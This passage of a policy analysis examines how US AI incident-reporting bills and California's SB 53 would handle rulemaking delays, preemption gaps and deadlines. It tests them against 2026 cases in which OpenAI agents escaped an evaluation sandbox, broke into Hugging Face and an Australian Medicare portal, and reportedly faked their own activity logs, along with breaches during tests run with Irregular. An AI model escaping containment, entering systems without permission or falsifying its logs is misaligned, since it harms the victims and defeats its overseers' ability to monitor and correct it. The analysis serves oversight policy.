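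### Which duties in the AI bills need a rule

The whole reporting duty in the House draft of Moran's bill depends on Commerce's rule. The bill lists the reportable events, so Commerce would have less to define than CISA did. But Commerce would still have to decide who must report, which was one of the main disputes over CIRCIA.

The FRONTIER Act depends much less on rules. The table shows when its main provisions would start under the July draft from the U.S. House. Provisions with no starting date in the bill take effect on enactment by default.

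| Provision | When it starts | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Developers tell law enforcement within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger to life | Enactment | Nothing |
| Developers publish a report on each new frontier model | Enactment | Nothing |
| The Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Enactment | Nothing |
| Developers report incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours | When the reporting channel opens | The Under Secretary opens the channel, due within 180 days |
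| Large developers send summaries of risks from internal use | When a separate channel opens | The Under Secretary opens that channel, due within 180 days |
| Large developers publish a safety framework and hire an auditor | One year after enactment | Nothing, though rules on the framework's contents are due within 180 days |
| Very large developers hire a licensed outside assessor | One year after the first suitable license | The Under Secretary issues licensing rules, due within 180 days, and then a license |
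| State attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers | When the rules allow | The Under Secretary issues rules, which have no deadline |

The 24-hour warning is therefore the only incident reporting duty that would apply from the first day. It would cover a loss of control that put someone's life in immediate danger, but not a theft of model weights with no sign of such danger.

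Opening a channel should take much less time than finishing a rule, because the Under Secretary would not need to publish a proposal or wait for comments. A secure web page and a few trained staff would be enough to start. But Commerce would first need an Under Secretary, whom the Secretary could appoint without waiting for Senate confirmation.

The bill doesn't specify what happens to incidents that developers discover before the reporting channel opens. Suppose a developer learned on 1 March 2027 that someone had stolen a model's weights, and the channel opened on 14 July. The 72-hour deadline would have passed more than four months earlier. The developer might argue that it could not have used a channel that did not exist and that no clause requires a late report. Congress should require developers to report, within 72 hours of the channel's opening, any incident they have learned of since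 enactment.

The provision for state attorneys general has a more serious gap. They could sue only after opting in, and they could opt in only under rules that the Under Secretary "may" issue. If the Under Secretary never issued those rules, no state could enforce the federal reporting duty. Congress could avoid this by letting attorneys general opt in by letter.

### When state duties end before federal reporting begins

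The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no starting date, so it would apply from enactment. If the clause displaces existing state laws, as the Act's sponsors seem to intend, developers could stop reporting to California and New York before federal reporting began.

Suppose the bill became law on 15 January 2027, and in March a model deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the state laws alone, the developer would have to report to both states. Under the bill, it would not have to report to the states and could not yet report to the Under Secretary, so it would not have to tell any government about the incident unless someone was in imminent danger.

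That gap would last up to 180 days if the Under Secretary met the deadline. CISA took about two-thirds more time than it was allowed for turning its proposal into a final rule. If the Under Secretary overran by a similar proportion, the federal channel would stay closed until November 2027.

The gap would be longer for some other duties. The preemption clause also covers state requirements for catastrophic risk transparency and outside audits, but the federal framework and audit duties would start a year after enactment. During that year, large developers might have no legal duty to publish or follow a safety framework. Some incidents that a framework would have helped them detect could go unnoticed.

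Reports of how long preemption would last have mixed up two texts. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explained that the three-year preemption clause in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would expire unless Congress renewed it. Keith later attributed the three-year limit to the "Frontier AI Act", but the FRONTIER Act's July text has no time limit. Its preemption would continue until Congress changed the law, even if the federal channel never opened.

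A time limit on preemption would not prevent a gap either. If Congress combined the June draft's three-year preemption with a reporting duty that needed a rule, like the one in Moran's bill, a law signed in January 2027 would displace state duties until January 2030. At CIRCIA's pace, the federal rule would not reach OIRA until July 2031, so developers would have no general duty to report to either level of government for those three years. Moran's bill has no preemption clause, so a late rule would leave the state duties in place.

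Trahan's rewritten version would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast. How much this would help depends on whether a court compares the state law with the federal duty as written or only with federal duties already in force. If the court uses the duty as written, California's weaker duty might end at enactment. If only duties in force count, California's would survive at least until the federal duty starts, because any state reporting duty is more protective than a federal one that has not started. The full text, once released, should show which comparison applies.

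### Ways to prevent a gap

Congress can put the definitions in the statute, as the FRONTIER Act mostly does. The agency then has less to write, and companies that dislike the law's scope must persuade Congress instead. But mistakes last longer. If "loss of control" turns out to cover thousands of harmless events, developers and the agency may have to keep using that definition until Congress amends the law. Arguing over definitions in Congress could also delay the bill itself. As a compromise, Congress could write working definitions that apply immediately and let the agency refine them by rule. These would stay in force until the agency finished its rule, so a late rule would not suspend the duty to report.

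To deal with a late channel, the law could require developers to report from the 90th day after enactment, whether or not the Under Secretary had opened it. But a fixed starting date can be unfair if compliance depends on something the agency has not done, as it does in the FRONTIER Act's registration clause. From one year after enactment, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement in the form that the Under Secretary prescribes. If the Under Secretary had not prescribed the form, the developer might have no way to comply, yet the bill sets a penalty of $10,000 a day.

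For incident reports, Congress could avoid that problem by naming a default recipient and specifying the minimum contents. Until the channel opened, a developer could send the short first notice to the Secretary of Commerce by any secure means. Early reports would vary in format and be harder to compare, but the government would at least receive them. Congress should also protect developers from fines for honest mistakes about the format during that period.

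An interim final rule takes effect before the public can comment, and the agency considers comments afterward. Federal law normally allows this only if the agency has good cause to skip the comment period, and courts apply that exception narrowly. Congress could expressly allow an interim final rule for the first designations under Moran's bill, which needs a quick rule more than the FRONTIER Act does.

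The main drawback of an interim rule is that companies must obey a text that nobody outside government has checked. If CISA had issued its 2024 proposal this way, roughly 316,000 organizations would have had to follow it while they were still pointing out its problems. The harm would be much smaller for an AI rule that covered only a few frontier developers, which could tell Commerce about a mistake within days. The agency might also lose interest in replacing an interim rule that worked tolerably well. An expiry date would push the agency to finish, but the reporting duty would end if it missed the date. It would be safer to keep the interim rule in force and require the agency to answer the comments publicly within a year.

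Congress could also delay preemption of each state duty until the corresponding federal duty is in force and developers have a working way to comply with it. State incident reporting would end when the federal channel opened, and state framework requirements would end when the federal ones started. Under the July text, a developer that dislikes reporting gains from every month the channel is late. If preemption depended on the channel, companies that want a single national standard would have a reason to press Commerce to open it.

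Delayed preemption would keep developers under several state laws for longer, which is the burden CCIA wants Congress to remove. States would also have to keep staff for duties that might end at short notice. These burdens seem modest for incident reporting, because developers already have to comply with California's law. It is harder to decide when the federal system is ready. If the Secretary made that decision alone, an administration hostile to state laws could declare the system ready when the office had no staff. The law should set conditions that a court can check, such as whether the channel accepts reports and whether someone is reviewing them. It should also restore the state duties if federal reporting stops for more than a short time, for example because Congress fails to fund the office.

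A voluntary reporting channel is the easiest remedy to start, and CISA already has one. Infosecurity Magazine notes that a federal program can protect voluntary reports to CISA from public disclosure. Commerce could open a similar channel for AI incidents while Congress debates mandatory reporting, and use the early reports to learn which questions developers misunderstand.

But a voluntary channel can't show how many incidents companies are hiding, since a developer could report harmless incidents and leave out the embarrassing ones. It may also make a late rule seem less urgent. When CISA announced its November reporting form, it did not say whether it would use the form under CIRCIA, so companies that learn it now may have to learn another later. Commerce could reduce this duplicated effort by basing its voluntary form on the questions it expected to make mandatory.

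## Testing the design on AI incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organizations' computer systems. Three of these cases show how the choices in a reporting law would work in practice. California's SB 53 was in force throughout. The federal AI bills had not passed and CISA had not published its rule, so the federal due dates below are hypothetical.

### The attack on Hugging Face

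In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for material that would help them pass the test.

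The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission during earlier work, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a hacking test but let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that an intruder has had administrator-level control of an internal service; they take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
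| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

SB 53 probably did not require a report of the attack. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack injured nobody and did not cause catastrophic damage, so the only item on California's list that could apply was deception of the developer.

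Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the conditions for that item. They found it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had used every available means to finish the task. They thought the hardest condition to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk," because the damage was limited. They also found that Illinois and New York use California's definition, so those laws would raise the same doubts.

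Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published an outside review on 26 August. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. In its own report, OpenAI calls the capabilities on display "a critical shift in the security landscape," which California could cite as evidence of increased risk. Both the state's conclusion and the opposite one are defensible.

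KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason why no report was due: SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is too broad, because the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that officials often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions until they have the information a report would provide. For example, the public learned of the faked logs five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

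The attack would probably be reportable under the FRONTIER Act, whose July text counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The bill is unclear about unfinished models, but that would not have mattered here because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on Hugging Face's servers. It could have mattered in May, when some of the early warning signs appeared during training runs. Moran's bill covers attempts to gain unauthorized access, so it would apply if the Secretary of Commerce had already designated OpenAI.

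### When OpenAI's report would have been due

The due date depends mainly on when OpenAI knew enough to have a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred.

| Date of reasonable belief | Due with 72 hours | Due with 7 days | Due with 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| 5 July | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August |

If the reporting period started on 20 July, its length would have made little difference. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next, so it could have met any of the three deadlines.

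If the reporting period had started on 5 July, a 72-hour report would have been due three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, a seven-day report in the middle of it, and a 15-day report a week after it ended. Arnold and Llerena suggest that events like this one may allow more relaxed deadlines, with a simple notice first if a full report would interfere with containment. The dates support the simple notice but not the relaxed deadline, at least for the first sign that agents are breaking into systems.

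OpenAI may not have had anything to report on 5 July, because the agents had compromised only one of its own services. The event qualifies as a loss of control if the definition includes entering any system without the owner's permission, since OpenAI had not let the agents administer that service. A definition limited to other companies' systems would exclude it.

OpenAI's own proposal for amending SB 53 might also exclude the internal break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation, but only for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits. The internal break-in fits only if "could" includes conduct that shows what a model might do to someone else. California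 should accept the extension to training and evaluation and also cover break-ins to the developer's own systems.

A report on 8 July might not have prevented the attack. Staff had already decided in June that the test could continue, and the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no general power to ask follow-up questions. But preparing the report might have alerted more people inside OpenAI. The company says its incident response leaders did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

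### What Hugging Face might have owed CISA

CISA's 2024 proposal would require Hugging Face to report the intrusion if the company was a covered entity, which would depend on its size or on whether it supplied software or services to the federal government. The intrusion would probably count as substantial, because the agents obtained credentials for the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

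Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, so it must have had a reasonable belief by then that an incident had occurred, and its report would have been due by 19 July at the latest. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, and a 72-hour deadline counted from then would have fallen on 23 July. The victim's duty would therefore have produced the first report, unless the developer's 72 hours had started with the earlier warning signs.

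A report to CISA might also have helped identify the source of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators found the address of an OpenAI system, which the company mentioned when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July. If Hugging Face had included the address in a report to CISA, the agency could have called OpenAI sooner. An earlier call would have gained little here because the attack had already ended, but it could have mattered if the agents had still been active.

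Neither report could replace the other, so CISA would need to send Hugging Face's report to Commerce quickly for someone to ask OpenAI for its own.

There was no federal duty to report the attack, so the authorities learned of it through voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company reported the attack to law enforcement. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

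### What an agency could have found out

The METR and Redwood review could not establish when a reporting period should have started. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, and both periods leave out May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed its security failures.

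An agency enforcing a deadline would have to examine those matters. The outside assessment that the FRONTIER Act allows after an incident could cover them, because OpenAI is almost certainly a very large developer. The law should also require each incident report to list earlier events of the same kind and the developer's response to each. OpenAI would then have had to explain its decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

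California Attorney General Rob Bonta used other laws to sue OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation, and the losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks. If the allegation is right, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the incidents. An agency could easily read 80 reports from one developer, which suggests that a fairly broad definition of loss of control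 need not overwhelm it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Notice on 10 September would have been too late under a 72-hour or seven-day limit, whichever day in August OpenAI learned of the access. Even if it learned on 31 August, those limits would have expired on 3 and 7 September. The notice would have met a 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August.

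In these calculations, the notice to Australia stands in for the required report, but a U.S. law would require a report to a U.S. agency. The results also depend on reading "learned" as having a reasonable belief. If an employee had seen convincing evidence in July and the company had confirmed it in August, even the 15-day limit would have passed.

The access may not have been a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, the doubts are the same as for the Hugging Face attack. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer depends on what "loss of control" means and on what the agent did. Getting past a login without permission is a much stronger case than opening a page anyone can visit.

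A definition based on the owner's permission handles this better, but the developer may have to ask the owner whether it gave permission, which is another reason to contact the owner early. A developer that already has good reason to think the agent had no permission should report without waiting for an answer.

A report to the U.S. government would not necessarily have reached Australia. The reporting provisions in the U.S. House draft of the FRONTIER Act do not require anyone to tell the owner of the affected system. The SB 53 text published by CounselStack allows California to pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments or victims.

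CIRCIA would probably not have filled the gap, since an Australian government agency is unlikely to be a covered entity. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States share selected information about AI incidents with close allies. They point out that the EU AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Such agreements would help with threats that affect many countries, but they are a slow way to reach one victim.

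A simpler rule would require the developer to notify the owner of any outside system that its model entered without permission, wherever the owner is, by the deadline for the first notice to the government. The law could allow a delay if police asked for one. OpenAI met that standard with Hugging Face, which it notified the day it found the connection. It took at least ten days, and possibly as many as 40, to notify the Australian government after learning of the access.

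After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of past training and test runs for similar behavior. A review like this could uncover dozens of old incidents, and a developer might want to study them all before reporting any. Even if the law let the developer combine related incidents in one report to the government, the developer should still have to warn each affected owner separately and promptly.

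Some foreign victims may first hear about an incident from others. Mission Local notes that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Tests run with an outside firm

Meta in August and Google in September disclosed breaches during tests run with Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks. These cases add a third party, because Irregular neither developed the model nor owned the system that the model entered.

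Under the FRONTIER Act, the developers would have had to file any required federal incident report, regardless of who was running the model. The bill does not treat lending a model to an evaluator as deployment, so the loan would not require a public release report, but the duty to report incidents would still apply. Irregular would have that duty only if it also qualified as a frontier developer.

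That leaves a gap if the evaluator notices first. Suppose an evaluator found a breach on 3 August and told the developer on 17 August. The developer's 72-hour report would be due on 20 August, 17 days after the evaluator found the breach. A court might treat the evaluator's knowledge as the developer's, but that could depend on their contract. An evaluator's duty to notify the developer therefore needs its own deadline, such as 24 hours, and the developer's reporting period should start no later than the end of it. This would limit the extra time a developer could gain by using an outside firm.

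When two companies run a test together, each may assume that the other is watching the model. If neither notices a breach, the reporting period never starts, whether the law allows 72 hours or 15 days. Breaches can go unreported for months. In July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

A duty to look for incidents would help more here than a shorter deadline. OpenAI's proposal to California would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. For tests run with an outside firm, the law could require the two companies to agree in writing who will watch the model's outside connections and who will check the logs afterward. The developer should remain responsible if neither company does so.

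The affected organization may be the only one to notice an incident, but it may not know whose model caused it. Hugging Face realized that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but could not identify the developer. When a victim's report suggests an AI agent was involved, Commerce should be able to ask frontier developers and their evaluators to check their logs within a few days.

Commerce should also be able to warn other developers that use the same evaluator. A fault in a shared test setup that causes one developer's breach may soon cause others. The FRONTIER Act's anonymized annual report, first due by 1 January 2028, would come too late to warn them. Adding the evaluator's name to the incident form would let Commerce spot the connection as soon as the first report arrived.

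### Whether anyone reported to California

There is no public sign that OpenAI, Meta or Google reported any of these incidents under SB 53. Constantin cites Politico's finding that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the state's disclosure rules. She adds that the breaches disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. Mission Local reached the same conclusion about those breaches and the German website.

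The Office of Emergency Services defended this result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That limit is reasonable for an ordinary hack of an AI company, but it is a poor reason to exclude attacks by the company's own models on others.

A developer could still have reported voluntarily without the public finding out, since California keeps incident reports out of public-records requests. The office may also have received some details in summaries of developers' risk assessments. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

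Even legislators cannot easily tell whether the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." California could publish the number of reports it receives each quarter, even if that number is zero, without revealing much about any one developer.

### Which design choices changed the outcome

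| Design choice | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Tests with Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold for developers | No effect, since OpenAI is well above it | No effect | No effect, since Meta and Google are well above it |
| Requiring injury before a loss of control counts | Probably removed the duty to report | Probably removed the duty to report | Probably removed the duty to report |
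| Exempting every incident during a test | Would remove the duty | Would matter only if the agent was being tested | Would remove the duty |
| Event that starts the reporting period | Moves a 72-hour report from 23 July to 8 July or earlier | Matters if staff had evidence before August | No effect if nobody noticed |
| Length of the deadline | No effect from 20 July; from 5 July, only 72 hours ends before the attack | Only a 15-day limit could have been met | No effect if nobody noticed |
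| Separate duty on the victim | Could produce a report by 19 July | Probably no effect, since the victim is a foreign government | Could produce the only report |
| Duty to notify the affected owner | No effect, since OpenAI did so the same day | Would have brought the warning forward | Helps only after someone notices |
| Duty to monitor models and check logs | Could have led to earlier action | Could have revealed the access before August | Matters most, because no report is due until someone notices |
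| Power to ask follow-up questions | Could establish what OpenAI knew in May and early July | Could establish the date in August | Could reveal other developers with the same problem |
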